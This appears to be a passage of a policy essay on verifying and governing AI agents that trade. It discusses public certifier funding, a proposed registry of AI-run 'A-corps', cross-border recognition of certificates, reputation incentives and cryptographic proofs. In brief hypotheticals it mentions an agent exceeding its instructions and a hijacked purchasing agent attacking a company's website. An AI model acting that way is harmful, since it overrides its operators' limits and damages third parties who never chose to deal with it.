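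The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If testing one agent thoroughly cost $20,000, the whole budget would pay for 500 tests. A public certifier would therefore need far more public funding, fees from operators, or private testers to do most of the work. It would also need some protection from politicians, as well as independence from its clients. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

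The government has not solved the identity problem for its own agents either. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), intelligence official Doug Cossa says that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### A state register with someone to sue

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the state to do more. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and the public keys of its agents.

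Suppose the manufacturer sets up an A-corp for purchasing. The agent signs its order for 400 valves, and the supplier checks the signature against the registry. The registry can also list limits for each key, such as a maximum of £5,000, a particular market and an end date. An order for £6,000 would then fail the check.

The main difference from the Agent Name Service is legal. Any action signed with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape a contract by arguing that one of its agents had gone beyond its instructions. The supplier wouldn't have to work out which of 17 short-lived copies of an agent had sent the order.

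The supplier might still not get its money, because owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. If the A-corp owed £4,800 for valves but held only £1,000, the supplier could be £3,800 short. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can already make owners pay when they commit fraud or leave a company with too little money, and would expand those powers if necessary. Suppliers could also refuse to deal with poorly funded A-corps.

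Arbel and colleagues expect demand from trading partners to encourage registration, but not enough. Some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and others would rather skip the check than risk losing a customer. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to verify an agent could share liability for the harm it caused. That would be a heavy burden for a small supplier, and they suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

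Existing company registers could do much of the administration, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software. But a criminal could pay someone else to act as the owner, as can happen with ordinary companies, and the registry wouldn't test agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents running an A-corp would obey the law to protect the assets they need to pursue their goals. This is a prediction about how future AI systems will respond to incentives, and the threat of losing assets wouldn't stop an agent that didn't notice it was doing harm.

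### When a certificate crosses a border

Even a good national scheme would cover only some of the agents that a supplier meets. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit an agent's tools and access to data, make particular people responsible, decide which actions need human approval, test agents before use, monitor them afterwards and tell users what an agent can do.

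The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for their agents. It does not create a certificate, so a manufacturer in Singapore could follow it carefully and have nothing official to show a supplier in Germany. An American manufacturer that followed NIST's guidelines would have the same problem.

Arbel and colleagues expect that countries will eventually recognise one another's A-corps, as they already recognise foreign companies. Recognising a test is harder than recognising a company, because a country has to accept how someone else ran the test, not just that the company exists. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement for several types of product in 1998, and parts of it never worked properly. Twenty countries would need 190 such agreements if they negotiated them in pairs.

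Under the AI Act, testers from outside the EU can act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. Accreditation bodies also inspect one another and accept one another's work under an international arrangement. Both arrangements help only when the two countries test for much the same thing.

Recognition can also weaken standards. If the supplier's country accepted certificates from all 20 countries, a dishonest operator could apply wherever the test was easiest, just as an intruder can attack whichever certificate authority is weakest. Accepting certificates only from a few strict countries would reduce this risk but would shut out honest operators certified in the other countries.

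Countries would have to share suspensions as well as approvals. If Germany copied Singapore's list only once a day, an agent that Singapore had suspended could keep connecting in Germany for up to a day. Recognition can also end for political reasons, as it did for British payment firms after Brexit.

### Managing without a certifier

Companies relied partly on reputation to trade with strangers long before anyone certified agents. Suppose a valve supplier makes £2,000 a month in profit from a network of buyers and could steal £15,000 in deposits before they noticed. If it could never trade there again, stealing would pay only if it expected to stay in business for less than seven and a half months. But if it could return under a new domain and win back its customers in three months, it would lose only £6,000, and stealing would pay.

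Reputation therefore depends on identities that are hard to replace. It also needs protection from fake reviews, since one operator could create 100 agents that buy from one another and report perfect service. Even honest new suppliers have no record. Buyers can limit their risk by starting with small orders or by paying through a third party that holds the money until the valves arrive. These precautions work better for valves than for confidential information, because nobody can return information once it has been shared.

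Another possibility is to prove particular facts instead of certifying the whole agent. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre announced in November 2026, uses an example very close to the valve purchase. In its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that its component meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound, but the records behind these claims are confidential. CCTI considers human auditors too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

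The supplier's bank could sign a statement of the supplier's cash and debts. The supplier's software would then produce a cryptographic proof that the signed cash figure is larger than the debt figure, without revealing either. The manufacturer's agent could check the proof with the bank's public key. No certifier would have to visit the supplier, and its competitors would learn nothing about its accounts.

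CCTI says that this can work without trusted intermediaries, but somebody still has to vouch for the original data. The manufacturer has to trust the bank and know that the supplier doesn't owe money elsewhere. A tamper-resistant sensor could sign pressure readings from a valve test, but a dishonest supplier could test one good valve 400 times. The method replaces trust in one general certifier with trust in the source of each fact, which is an improvement when the source is independent and has nothing to gain from lying.

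CCTI also calls for agents to be able to prove their reasoning. Such a proof might show that a particular model produced a quote from particular inputs. This would help with unannounced model changes, but the quote could still be wrong.

CCTI's central hypothesis is that cryptographic proofs would let agents reach agreements that humans, or AI without such proofs, could not. It has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's agency for ambitious research. The grant comes from *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million that invites proposals for basic research and for open-source agents and tools for negotiation and verifiable reporting. It will take time to find out how many useful business claims can be proved cheaply.

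Reputation and proofs work only if the two sides chose to deal with each other and can walk away. Arbel and colleagues give the example of someone who had no such choice, a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI system was driving. If a hijacked purchasing agent attacked a company's website, the company would likewise have had no chance to ask for a proof or look up the agent's record.
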